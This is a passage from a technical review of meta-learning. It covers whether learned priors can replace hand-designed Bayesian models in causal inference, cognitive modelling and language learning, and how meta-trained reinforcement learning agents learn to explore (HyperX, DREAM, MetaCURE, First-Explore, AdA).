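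The last reply is that tasks can come from real data, as the strong reading requires. CausalPFN's 337 real tables hold more than a billion values, and no expert designed the patterns in them. Such tables could help a lot with ordinary prediction, because a network can be trained to predict a hidden column whose true values are known. But they don't include the true causal effects. Balazadeh and colleagues took characteristics and outcomes from real tables but had to invent the treatment, and with it the causal relationship that the network learns to recover. A large collection of ordinary datasets, each paired with a randomised trial of the same question, would supply real causal tasks. Robertson and colleagues cite the scarcity of real data with known effects as a reason for relying on synthetic tests.

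## Comparisons with human learners and hand-written Bayesian models

A psychologist who models how people learn wants a model that gives the same answers as people, including their mistakes, whereas a statistician estimating a drug's effect wants the correct answer. The psychologist's prior is therefore a claim about what people expect, and a learned prior has to match those expectations before it can replace a hand-written one.

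### Networks in place of Bayesian models of the mind

Binz and colleagues want to use meta-trained networks for rational analysis, a standard method in psychology. The researcher describes a task and the environment in which people face it, works out the best possible behaviour, and compares this with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the comparison. Researchers usually derive the best behaviour from a Bayesian calculation, but Binz and colleagues would derive it from a fully trained network. They reason that such a network can capture any human behaviour that the Bayesian model can. They don't claim that people acquire learning abilities in a similar way.

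Binz and colleagues also give two arguments for meta-learning that concern realism, in addition to those about intractable inference and missing likelihoods. Researchers can build findings from neuroscience into a network's design, and they can limit its resources. Giving the network fewer units reduces its working memory, and using fewer bits for its weights simplifies its learning rule. In a 2020 study that they review, a network with a single hidden unit made several of the mistakes that people make with probabilities. For example, it neglected base rates, as people do when they judge a positive medical test without considering how rare the disease is.

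A 2022 study limited the bits instead, and trained a network to choose between two options using several clues. Given information about which clues were most informative, the network relied on the best one and ignored the rest. Given only whether each clue counted for or against an option, it weighted them all equally. Follow-up experiments found that people use the same shortcuts in the same circumstances. This is good evidence for the approach because the network's behavior predicted in advance when each shortcut would appear.

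Other comparisons went less well. In one, people and networks uncovered the tiles of a 7 × 7 grid, looking for red tiles and trying to avoid blue ones. Some grids followed a simple rule, while others had similar statistics but no rule. People did better on the grids with rules, but networks did better on the others, even after training only on grids with rules. That training did not by itself give the networks a human-like preference for rules, though they became more like people when the researchers also trained them to reproduce people's descriptions of the grids.

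### Objections and replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries. *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition* (Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that having to specify the inference problem is an advantage. A psychologist who writes that people expect 98.8% of functions to be linear has made a claim that others can test. A network trained on a large set of functions may predict people's behaviour equally well without showing what people expect. *Bayes beyond the predictive distribution* (Székely and Orbán, 2024) also defends specifying the problem.

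In their reply, *Meta-learning* (2024), Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues say that researchers can also test different assumptions with networks, by defining a task distribution for each set of assumptions, training a network on samples from it, and comparing the results. That is true, but a researcher who does this still writes the prior by choosing the task distribution, so only the inference method differs from that of a hand-written Bayesian model.

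Ong and colleagues also point out that meta-learning needs training data that resemble the test data, whereas people build and revise theories of how the world works. Ong and colleagues prefer probabilistic programming, in which a hypothesis is a program that makes random choices, and learning can include a search for new programs. Binz and colleagues answer that a network could train on a distribution over such programs. This would make inference faster for the kinds of program in the training set, but they don't explain how the network would arrive at a theory of a different kind. In their original article, they say they would not expect a network trained on insect lengths to find its way through a maze. They hope to train on far more diverse tasks, and they regard large language models as a special case of this, with the whole internet as the task distribution.

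Two other commentaries are about where the training tasks should come from. Prat and Lamm, in *The hard problem of meta-learning is what-to-learn*, see this as the basic difficulty and note that evolution solved it for animals. Calderan and Visalli ask what justifies the choice of training data, since meta-trained models have priors too. Binz and colleagues agree that these models have priors, but reply that a network needs only samples from the prior, which researchers can collect.

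In one example, a procedure called Gibbs sampling with people collected samples of the patterns that participants expect, and a network was trained on them without anyone having a formula for the prior. In another, a language model wrote realistic classification problems, and a network trained on these reproduced many known effects in how people learn categories. Both come closer than most simulator experiments to the strong reading of the replacement claim. However, the tasks in the second come from the language model, and the problems it generates may not be typical of those people meet in life.

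Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024), in *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, object that meta-learned models are hard to interpret and hard to prove wrong, partly because they have so many parameters. Binz and colleagues answer that training sets the parameters to do well on the task, without using human data. For example, a network trained to predict insect lengths is not fitted to people's guesses, so its predictions can fail to match them. This is a fair answer, but a researcher can still try different architectures and task distributions until one fits the human data.

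### Putting a hand-written prior into a network

Language is the best-developed case. In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) set out to give a network chosen expectations about language. They designed a space of possible languages with certain rules for building syllables, then used MAML to find starting weights from which a network could learn any of these languages quickly. The starting weights encode what the languages have in common, such as which sounds to treat as vowels, and the network learns the rest from the particular language it is given.

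McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from a Bayesian model that Yang and Piantadosi built in 2022. The model learns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. It describes each language as a combination of basic operations, such as "one or more copies of", and gives shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. It can learn many languages from ten or fewer examples.

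To transfer this prior, McCoy and Griffiths wrote a similar generator of languages and used MAML again, with 25,000 training episodes. Each episode's task was to learn a language newly drawn from the prior.

They then tested the network on Yang and Piantadosi's 56 languages, none of which had appeared in its training. It learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian program. The same network without this training needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes.

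This speed allowed McCoy and Griffiths to try the prior on real English, which the Bayesian program cannot handle. They used 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. With all the data, the prepared network scored 19.67, only slightly better than the ordinary network's 19.75. The gain was larger when data were scarce. In the best case, a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text scored 51.2 with the preparation and 57.4 without it.

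The prior also had effects that McCoy and Griffiths had predicted from its basic operations. One operation repeats a unit any number of times, and the prepared network was usually better at judging sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Another operation copies a string, and the prepared network responded more strongly when a sentence had just occurred. Most other points of grammar showed no clear pattern. When the researchers removed the nested sentences from one test, the two networks scored 0.733 and 0.732.

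*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the method to learning concepts from a few examples. In both studies an expert still writes the prior, so the work supports only the weak reading of the claim that learned priors can replace hand-designed hypotheses. The practical benefit is that a neural network can apply the expert's prior to data that the original model could not process.

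### A simplicity prior or a counter

Better learning doesn't show that the network acquired the prior it trained on. MAML adapts by gradient descent, so the theorem about memory-based networks doesn't cover it. McCoy and Griffiths rely instead on the result by Grant and colleagues that MAML can be interpreted as hierarchical Bayes. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) point out in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that this result shows only that MAML learns some prior, which depends on the network's architecture and may be nothing like the task distribution.

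Goodale and colleagues suspected that the training had installed useful mechanisms, such as a counter, which a network needs to check whether a string has as many b's as a's. Ordinary training on a few strings may never find weights that count, even if such weights exist. Starting weights that already contain a counter would make many languages easier to learn, whether or not they also bias the network toward simpler ones.

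Their first experiment varied the simplicity of the training languages. They generated 5,000 languages, spread evenly over a range of description lengths, and trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on more complex ones. If the networks had absorbed a preference for the kind of language they were trained on, those that favoured complexity should have generalised worse. For example, given the strings a, aa and aaa, a learner that prefers simple rules will guess "any number of a's", while one that prefers complex rules may guess only those three strings. Both groups did much better than networks without meta-training, and the two groups did not clearly differ from each other.

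The second experiment distinguishes the two explanations more clearly, because it meta-trains each network on a single language. One of these languages, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, contains abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on. In each episode the researchers replaced a, b and c with three different symbols chosen at random from seven, which gives 210 versions of the same pattern. A Bayesian learner whose prior contained only these versions could never learn a language of balanced brackets, because it would give every such language a probability of zero. If meta-training copies the task distribution into the network, a network meta-trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ should also fail to learn these languages.

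The benefit of training depended on the kind of memory the training language required. Languages that need only a fixed number of memory states, such as "any number of a's", gave little or no benefit. Languages that require counting or something similar helped networks learn other languages, including the easier ones. Networks trained on a single language of this more demanding kind learned the other test languages at least as well as networks trained on 5,000 languages.

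When Goodale and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a related recurrent network that earlier work had found unable to count in this way, the benefit of meta-training disappeared. This fits their explanation, but the two designs differ in other ways, and the researchers did not look inside the LSTMs for a counter. The preference for complexity was also mild, since by their own account it favoured languages of medium complexity.

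Even so, the single-language result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network acquired the Bayesian model's probabilities. It is compatible with the looser claim that the network has an inductive bias in the broad sense, since a network that already has a counter will find counting rules sooner than other rules that fit the same strings. But that bias can't be inferred from the list of training languages.

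### What happens on longer strings and with longer training

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one of McCoy and Griffiths' 40 published networks, chosen at random. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training the network on a new language after 6 passes through the data when it had ten example strings, and after 15 when it had a hundred. Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes. The network's error on the training strings kept falling, but its error on a million test strings rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had occurred in training.

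A Bayesian who rereads the same ten strings keeps the same beliefs, but each pass moves the network's weights further from their starting point, which weakens the influence of its prior. Stopping early could count as part of the prior because it keeps the weights near the start. However, Well and colleagues argue that the existing proof of this applies to linear regression, and that nothing in MAML determines the right number of passes. The researchers chose that number by hand, so their choice, as well as the learned prior, limited how far the data moved the network.

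The second finding is that the network can get a perfect score without learning the language's rule. McCoy and Griffiths, following Yang and Piantadosi, compared only the 25 most probable strings in the language with the network's top 25. Well and colleagues instead tested whether the network predicted the end of a string at the right point. In the language aⁿbⁿ, that point comes after exactly as many b's as a's. After training on 1,000 strings, the network had a perfect score on the original measure but predicted the end correctly only up to n = 38. Beyond that, it predicted the end too early, by a growing margin. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct up to n = 45. The Bayesian program had learned the actual rule, which works for any n.

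In this language each additional pair of letters has a probability of two thirds, so only about one string in five million goes beyond n = 38. A test of average performance would almost never include one. This is a real example of the problem Li and Teng constructed in theory, where good average performance can coexist with undetected failure on rare cases. The network's average loss was also somewhat above the optimum, at 0.306 against 0.273, so it made errors on shorter strings too.

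These findings undermine the claim that the network behaves like the Bayesian model. They don't affect the comparison with ordinary networks, because McCoy and Griffiths used the same stopping rule and scoring method for both kinds of network, so the conclusion that meta-training helps a network learn from fewer examples still holds.

### Learning how causes combine

Hierarchical Bayesian models are the main alternative to meta-trained networks, because they also learn their priors from earlier problems. They place a prior over possible priors and update it as evidence comes in. Suppose a child has a light that needs either one good battery or two, and considers both equally likely. The child also knows that half of all batteries are good. The child tries one battery, and the light stays off. This was certain if the light needs two batteries and had a chance of one half if it needs one, so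 the odds are now 2 to 1 that it needs two. A second battery also fails on its own, and the odds become 4 to 1. Then the child puts in both together and the light comes on, which is possible only if it needs two, so the child can test new batteries in pairs from then on.

From the last test, the child learned about the light as well as the batteries, which will help with every later problem. Jiang and Lucas asked whether people choose tests for this reason. In two experiments with 14 conditions, participants tried out objects on a "blicket detector", a machine that responds when the right objects are placed on it. Their choices fitted a hierarchical model that selects tests for information about both the objects at hand and the overhypothesis, here the rule for how objects combine to activate the machine. Participants also used what they had learned about the rule to choose better tests in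 later problems.

Kosoy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, built a computer version of the detector that both children and machine learners could explore. The children explored quite differently from an agent that picks the most informative test each time. In a companion paper from the same year, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, many leading machine-learning methods had trouble generalising when the rule varied, although young children learn such rules spontaneously. Those methods are now old, and the comparison was unequal because children already have years of experience with causes and effects.

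A hierarchical model can also learn much more abstract knowledge. In *Learning a theory of causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011) asked whether a learner could discover the general principles of causation from events that occur together. They wrote these principles and a range of alternatives in a logical language, and had the model learn both the right theory and the causes in each of several systems. The model often learned the correct theory before it had worked out the causes in any particular system. They call this the "blessing of abstraction", and it happens because every system provides evidence about the general theory, while evidence about a system's causes comes only from that system.

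Goodman and colleagues' model needed far less evidence than Dasgupta and colleagues' agents, and its conclusion was a statement in logic. But it was limited to theories expressible in its logical language, and its data consisted of neatly labelled events.

### Data, design and inspection

All these cases involve the same tradeoff. A hierarchical model learns from a handful of problems because its designer has already supplied the candidate hypotheses. A meta-trained network needs thousands of tasks, which take almost no effort to generate with a simulator but a great deal of work to create by hand. In return, the network can be applied to messy data such as parents' speech.

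Binz and colleagues argue that hierarchical models can build priors only within a class of functions fixed in advance. Jiang and Lucas's 400 rules illustrate this limit. Networks have similar limits, but they are harder to see. When Goodale and colleagues replaced an LSTM with a GRU, they lost the whole benefit of meta-training, and McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well with transformers. As in the regression experiments, the architecture and the length of training determine part of the prior.

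The two routes differ most in how easily researchers can inspect the result. A hierarchical model lists a probability for every rule, so they can see that it now gives a high probability to lights needing two batteries. But two further research groups had to run new experiments to find out whether the language network had learned a preference for simplicity, and they could only test its behaviour. Binz and colleagues consider this lack of transparency perhaps the most significant drawback of meta-learning. They add that changing an assumption, such as that the environment is stable, can be quick in a Bayesian model but requires retraining a network from scratch. For these reasons, they expect meta-learning to complement Bayesian inference rather than replace it.

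Ong and colleagues suggest that a learner could use fast, meta-trained inference when a familiar model applies, and compute its inferences from scratch when it has to build or extend a model. They point to Zhou, Feinman and Lake's 2024 model of how people learn visual concepts, which combines a Bayesian search over programs with meta-learning. Its hypotheses remain readable to people, and its neural component accounts for some of the human behaviour that the programs alone do not explain.

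## Exploration in meta-trained reinforcement learning agents

A meta-trained agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its learned prior also affects which evidence it gets. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng et al., 2021) separates two problems that this creates. Task exploration means gathering information inside a new task to do well in it. Meta-exploration means trying different ways of exploring during training, so that training can find and reinforce a good one. Even a perfectly trained agent may explore a new task badly if it trained on the wrong mixture of tasks. If meta-exploration fails, the agent explores badly even on the tasks it trained on.

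### A good explorer in the wrong world

Suppose an agent has 20 pulls on two arms. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B pays 1 every time in some tasks and 0 every time in others. Staying with A earns 10. Trying B once and then keeping the better arm earns 20 if B is good and 9.5 if it is bad. If B is good with probability p, trying it earns an average of

20p + 9.5(1 − p) = 9.5 + 10.5p

This is more than 10 only if p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

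An agent that never tries B earns 10 per task. If B is good in 1% of training tasks, trying it earns 9.605 on average, so a perfectly trained agent never does. The same agent still won't try B in a world where B is good half the time, even though trying it once would earn 14.75 on average.

The agent cannot discover its mistake, because A's reward is 0.5 in both worlds and it never sees B's reward. A predictor with the same prior could identify the kind of task from a single reward from B. Li and Teng's bound limits how much worse the predictor does when the task distribution changes, since good B arms have become only 50 times more common, but the bound does not cover an agent that chooses its own data.

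Whether to try B also depends on the length of the task. With n pulls, trying B is worthwhile if p is above 1/(n + 1), so at 100 pulls it is barely worthwhile when B is good in 1% of tasks. Training an agent only on 20-pull tasks does not reward it for learning this.

### Why training may not find good exploration

An agent may not learn to explore even when the training tasks do reward exploration. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot gets no reward for finding the ingredients unless it can cook with them, and it cannot learn to cook until it finds them. If one policy learns both skills from the final reward, neither is reinforced until the other works.

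The two-armed bandit shows how this can eliminate exploration. Suppose B is good in a quarter of tasks. Trying B once and then keeping the better arm earns 12.1 on average, while staying with A earns 10. But an untrained agent that tries B and then picks arms at random earns only 7.4, so training pushes it towards A and it loses the experience it needs to learn what to do after trying B. Exploring earns more than staying with A only if the agent already chooses the better arm on more than about 78% of its later pulls.

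Liu and colleagues analyse a case in which one action in an exploration episode reveals which action will be rewarded in the next episode, and the others reveal nothing. At first the agent doesn't know how to use this information, so it gives the revealing action a low value and rarely chooses it. With eight actions, an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time will pick the revealing one by chance about once in 80 episodes. The agent eventually learns, but in their general version of the problem, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the length of the exploration episode.

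Not every meta-trained agent gets stuck like this. Wang and colleagues' agent, for example, learned to give up immediate reward for the clue from the eleventh arm. Researchers have made the problem much harder by using long tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent gets nothing until it succeeds or comes close. Dense rewards, by contrast, guide the agent at every step, for example by increasing as it approaches a target.

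### Structured noise

Many reinforcement learning agents explore by adding random noise to each action separately. In a robot this mostly produces jitter, because the random movements tend to cancel out. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues, 2018) introduced MAESN, which randomises whole plans instead. It draws a list of random numbers from a bell curve at the start of each episode and feeds the same list to the policy at every step. One draw might make a robot push the red block, and another the blue one. MAESN builds on MAML, so it trains the policy to do well after one gradient step on the mean and width of the bell curve.

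Gupta and colleagues tested MAESN on three families of simulated tasks, with 100 training tasks in each. A robotic hand had to find out which of several blocks to push to a target, and a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot each had to find a hidden goal. MAESN learned new tasks faster than MAML, RL² (the recurrent method of Duan and colleagues) and agents that learned from scratch. Only MAESN adapted effectively with the four-legged robot, which has to coordinate its legs to move. On the block-pushing tasks, agents that learned from scratch were slower but eventually did almost as well as MAESN.

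All the meta-learning methods in this comparison received dense rewards based on the distance to the goal during training, and sparse rewards only in the test. Gupta and colleagues explain that if a task is too hard to learn from scratch, a meta-learner will also struggle to make progress on it. They suggest that very large samples or exploration bonuses could replace the dense rewards in later work. Their experiments show that an agent can store a good exploration strategy and use it in new tasks, but they leave meta-exploration unsolved. Computing the dense rewards also requires knowing where the goal is in every training task.

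Random plans are also less efficient than a systematic search. An agent that picks one of five blocks at random each time needs five attempts on average to find the right one, while an agent that remembers and skips the blocks it has tried needs three. Memory-based agents could in principle learn the systematic search.

### Bonuses for new beliefs

Zintgraf and colleagues developed HyperX for training with sparse rewards. It builds on VariBAD, a 2020 method that trains one network to summarise the agent's beliefs about the current task and another to choose actions based on those beliefs and the agent's situation. HyperX adds two bonuses to the reward during training.

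The first bonus rewards the agent for reaching new combinations of situation and belief, called hyper-states. A fixed network with random weights, g, turns each hyper-state into a list of numbers, and a second network, f, learns to predict that list for the hyper-states the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared prediction error, ‖f − g‖², which is large for unfamiliar hyper-states and shrinks as the agent returns to them. Different ways of exploring produce different beliefs, even in the same place, so this bonus encourages the agent to vary how it explores.

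But early in training the beliefs carry no information, and the agent can wrongly treat everything as familiar. The second bonus therefore encourages visits to places where the belief network predicts rewards or movements badly, since the network needs data from there. Both bonuses fade to zero during training, so the trained agent pursues only the real reward.

In one test, a treasure lay somewhere on a circle around a mountain, and the agent had 100 steps to find it. The agent could walk around the circle until it reached the treasure, or climb the mountain, at a higher penalty per step, to see the treasure and then go straight there. Climbing is better on average. HyperX learned to climb in all ten training runs, while VariBAD, RL² and another belief-based method always learned to walk around the circle. With only the novelty bonus, HyperX also learned to walk around the circle, and with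 only the prediction-error bonus, it learned to climb in about 70% of runs.

In another test, three goals worth 1, 10 and 100 unlocked one after another. The third was in the room where the agent had started. VariBAD stopped at the first goal. A bonus for visiting new places got it to the second, but the starting room was no longer new, so it had no incentive to go back. HyperX went back because being there after finding the second goal was a new combination of place and belief.

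A third test separates failures of exploration from failures of inference. A simulated runner has to go either forwards or backwards, but gets no useful reward until it is at least five units from where it started. The best strategy is to run far enough in one direction to learn which way is right, then turn round if necessary. Average returns were:

| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| Six earlier meta-learning methods | −1.1 to −0.1 |
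| HyperX | 819.6 |
| HyperX with the novelty bonus only | 462 |
| HyperX with the prediction-error bonus only | −0.7 |
| Agent given the exact Bayesian belief, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Agent given the exact belief, bonus for new places | 639 |
| Agent given the exact belief, bonus for new hyper-states | 824 |

Three of the six earlier methods were not designed to adapt within a single episode, so their scores are less informative. The most informative result is for the agent with the exact belief. There are only two possible tasks, both equally likely, and Zintgraf and colleagues gave this agent the correct prior and updated its belief for it. It still failed without a bonus, so a correct prior and exact inference are not enough to produce good exploration.

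HyperX also beat VariBAD when a four-legged robot had to search for a hidden goal. But several standard benchmarks left no room for improvement because VariBAD could already solve them. Zintgraf and colleagues say that many such benchmarks need little exploration. Good scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a method can explore.

### Separate training for exploring and exploiting

Another approach is to stop making exploration and exploitation depend on each other during training. DREAM, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives every training problem an identity number and learns in two parts:

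- **Exploitation:** the agent receives a code z, computed from the identity number, and learns to solve the problem with it. A penalty on the information in z removes anything the agent does not need, such as the colour of the kitchen walls.
- **Exploration:** a separate policy learns to collect evidence from which another network can work out z. At each step it earns log q(z | evidence after the step) − log q(z | evidence before the step), minus a small charge for time. Here q is the probability that the other network gives to the right code.

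Each training kitchen has a number, so the chef agent can memorise where its ingredients are and learn to cook before it learns to search. The exploration policy gets a reward for every useful discovery, even if the cooking is still poor. A new kitchen has no useful number, so the agent explores first, infers a code for the kitchen from what it finds, and uses that code to cook.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM in a grid where four coloured buses led to four possible goals, and each bus's destination changed between problems. The agent had one episode to explore and another to reach a goal. In one version, a map showed where the buses went. DREAM learned to read the map and then take the right bus, while two methods that trained exploration and goal-reaching together did no better than an agent that never explored. VariBAD eventually did no better either. Another version added useless grey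 buses, and DREAM wasted its exploration on them if the researchers removed the penalty on information.

Thompson sampling also fails here, even with an exact posterior, for the same reason as on Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit. It samples one set of bus routes from the posterior and acts as if they were correct, so looking at the map appears to gain nothing.

In a 3D version, the agent had to walk around a barrier to read a sign that gave the colour of the object to collect. It lost a point for collecting the wrong object. DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign, while the end-to-end methods learned to avoid all the objects. This test had only three problems, so it is better evidence about learning to explore than about generalising to new problems. DREAM also came close to the best possible return on a held-out problem in a cooking test, though the researchers held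 out only one of 64 problems.

DREAM's main drawback is that it needs an identity number for each training task. These numbers are easy to assign in a simulator, but they help only if the same tasks recur during training, because the agent can't memorise anything useful under a number it sees once. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Exploratory Task Clustering* (Chu and Wang, 2023) does without task identities and trains the agent to first find out which group of similar tasks it is in. DREAM's agent also has to solve the training tasks when it knows their identity, which can be hard if rewards are very sparse.

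*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses task identities to define a different exploration bonus. It trains one network to predict what happens next from the agent's experience so far, and another to predict it from the identity of the task. The bonus is the first network's error minus the second's. Both networks predict pure noise equally badly, so their errors cancel and the agent gets no bonus for it. In a noisy part of one test environment, the second network's average error was 1.312, but the average bonus was only −0.006. A simpler curiosity bonus would have led the agent to keep returning to the noise.

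MetaCURE learned without dense rewards and clearly beat earlier methods on six sets of simulated movement tasks. It also had the highest success rates on two sets of robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, where the agent got a reward only when it succeeded.

However, when Zintgraf and colleagues added MetaCURE's bonus to VariBAD on the forwards-or-backwards test, the agent scored −0.3. The bonus led the agent to the point where rewards began but did not reward it for turning round afterwards. Adding the hyper-state bonus as well raised the score to 811. This tested only MetaCURE's bonus, not the whole system. The two groups also report different results on Meta-World. Zintgraf and colleagues found that VariBAD could solve sparse versions of its tasks and that HyperX beat MetaCURE by a large margin, while Zhang and colleagues found that only one of their baselines, PEARL, made any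 real progress. Differences in the tasks or in how sparse the rewards were may explain this, but the methods' ranking is not settled.

### When exploration costs reward

Sparse rewards give an agent no guidance, but in some tasks the rewards train it not to explore. Norman and Clune (2023) argue in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that earlier methods fail on such tasks however long they train. HyperX's bonuses can temporarily outweigh the reward lost by exploring, but they fade during training. If the agent has not learned to use its discoveries by then, exploring only lowers its reward.

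First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploit policy learns from episodes that match or beat the best return so far. The explore policy learns from episodes after which the exploit policy does better than before, regardless of the rewards the explore policy earns itself. After training, the researchers test how many episodes of exploration give the highest total reward, and the agent then explores for that many episodes in every new task.

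They compared it with other methods in three environments:

- **Bandit:** the first arm always pays 0.5. The others pay 0 on average, but some pay more than 0.5. The agent has 100 pulls.
- **Dark treasure rooms:** the agent cannot see its surroundings in a grid. Each hidden object is worth between −4 and 2, and only a third of them have positive values. On average, the agent has to return to the good ones more than three times to make up for the cost of finding them.
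- **Ray maze:** the agent navigates a 3D maze with three reward locations. Each has a 30% chance of paying +1 and otherwise costs 1. The agent can see the locations but has to visit one to find out which kind it is.

| Method | Bandit | Treasure rooms | Ray maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
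| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | – | – |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

RL² learned to pull only the first arm in four of its five training runs on the bandit, for a total reward of exactly 50. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which avoids every penalty. No agent can average more than 0.64 in the maze, so First-Explore did quite well there.

Norman and Clune also changed the rewards to check their explanation. When the first arm gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, RL² explored and earned a high total, although no strategy could earn more than before. When every hidden object in the treasure rooms was worth between 0 and 2, the other methods moved around and collected reasonable totals. This is good evidence that these methods had failed to explore because exploring meant losing reward. There is no bandit comparison with VariBAD and HyperX because both did very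 badly even on the easier version. The researchers suspect that the wide range of possible rewards did not suit them.

HyperX did learn to climb the mountain in its own experiment, but the penalty for climbing was only slightly higher than the one for walking around, and the view from the top helped the agent make up for it within the same episode. In the treasure rooms, the agent had to make up for its losses over several later episodes.

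First-Explore has its own limits. The explore policy gets credit only if the next exploit episode improves, so it would get none for finding a key to a room it could search later. First-Explore also explores for a fixed number of episodes, even if it finds what it needs sooner. It ignores negative rewards while exploring, and Norman and Clune warn that a real chef robot trained this way could damage the kitchen or endanger people. They suggest adding a safety penalty. They do not claim that the method trains efficiently.

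Better meta-exploration does not solve the problem of a world that differs from the training tasks. In the two-armed bandit where B is good in 1% of tasks, First-Explore would settle on zero exploration episodes, and its agent would never try B either. But it might recover more easily than a single policy, because if its explore policy had learned to test B, a developer who noticed that the world had changed could choose a new number of exploration episodes without retraining the network.

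### The adaptive agent

All these experiments used narrow families of tasks, and an obvious response is to train on many more. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube behind. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment to discover them. It gets up to six attempts at each training task and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next.

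AdA is a transformer trained with sparse rewards for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks drawn in advance. Given more attempts, it did better on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. On 30 hand-written tasks, its scores improved about as quickly as those of human players, some of whom reported lag in the controls. In one of these tasks, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right combination, then repeated it more efficiently.

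The number of tasks did matter. Networks trained on 25 billion tasks did better than networks of the same size trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks where scores were lowest. But three other ingredients were also important:

- **A curriculum:** most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from. An automatic system kept selecting tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room for improvement, and agents trained on a uniform sample did much worse.
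- **Attention-based memory:** a standard recurrent network did not adapt successfully, but adding attention to it recovered most of the transformer's performance.
- **A teacher:** a transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. It did better only when it first learned to imitate a smaller trained agent.

These results weaken the idea that memory-based agents cannot learn to explore when rewards are sparse. They provide less evidence about exploration that requires giving up reward. In AdA's world, the agent gets a reward only while it meets its goal, so a failed experiment takes time but carries no penalty. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA would struggle if it had to give up reward to explore, but they did not test this.

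AdA also failed on a handwritten task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in its training world. The team showed AdA human demonstrations of some tasks. These sometimes helped a great deal, but they could not overcome the limits of the training distribution, much as prefixes could not in Genewein and colleagues' coin experiments.

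More recent work has improved transfer between kinds of task. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent with a long memory, trained on many kinds of robot-arm task from Meta-World. On kinds of task not seen in training, its success rate was up to about 40% higher than earlier methods achieved. This shows that a learned way of adapting can carry over to some new kinds of task, though these still used the same kind of robot arm. *METTA* also reports that VariBAD still learned slowly with sparse rewards, probably because it could not update its belief about the task until it had explored successfully. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports that training language models across episodes improves their performance on unseen tasks.

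### What more tasks can fix

Adding more training tasks can solve the first problem only if it changes the mixture of tasks. If B is good in 1% of two-armed bandits, an agent trained on a million of them learns the same policy as one trained on a thousand. To make the agent try B, a designer has to raise the share of bandits in which B is good above 1/21.

Exploring too much does less harm here than exploring too little. An agent that always tries B loses only 0.395 per task in the world where B is rarely good, while an agent that never tries it loses 4.75 in the world where B is good half the time. A designer who doesn't know which of these worlds the agent will face should train it to try B if there is more than about an 8% chance of the second world. This is a sensible way to choose the training tasks, but someone has to supply a prior for how likely each world is.

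Training on records of real decisions, as Binz and colleagues hope to do, may not remove the need for that judgement. If the people in the records always chose A, the records contain no information about how often B would have been good. Someone would first have to run experiments with B.

Training on more tasks of the same kind does not solve meta-exploration. Norman and Clune drew the arms in their bandits from a continuous range, so RL² had plenty of different tasks, but most runs still learned to pull only the first arm. Changing the rewards helped because it let the agent explore without losing reward while it learned to exploit.

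A curriculum can do the same. If B is good half the time, trying it loses no reward on average, and any tendency to stay with the better arm increases reward. An agent could learn on these tasks first and then move to tasks where B is good a quarter of the time. By then it might choose the better arm on more than 78% of its later pulls, in which case exploring would increase its total reward from the start of training on the new tasks. AdA's much better results with a curriculum fit this explanation, although the AdA experiments did not test it directly.

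A curriculum also changes how often the agent encounters each kind of task, and those frequencies form its prior. An agent trained mainly on bandits where arm B is often good may keep trying arm B on tasks where it is rarely good. To avoid this, a designer can finish training on the mixture of tasks the agent will face, if that mixture is known.

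## Exploration in language-model agents

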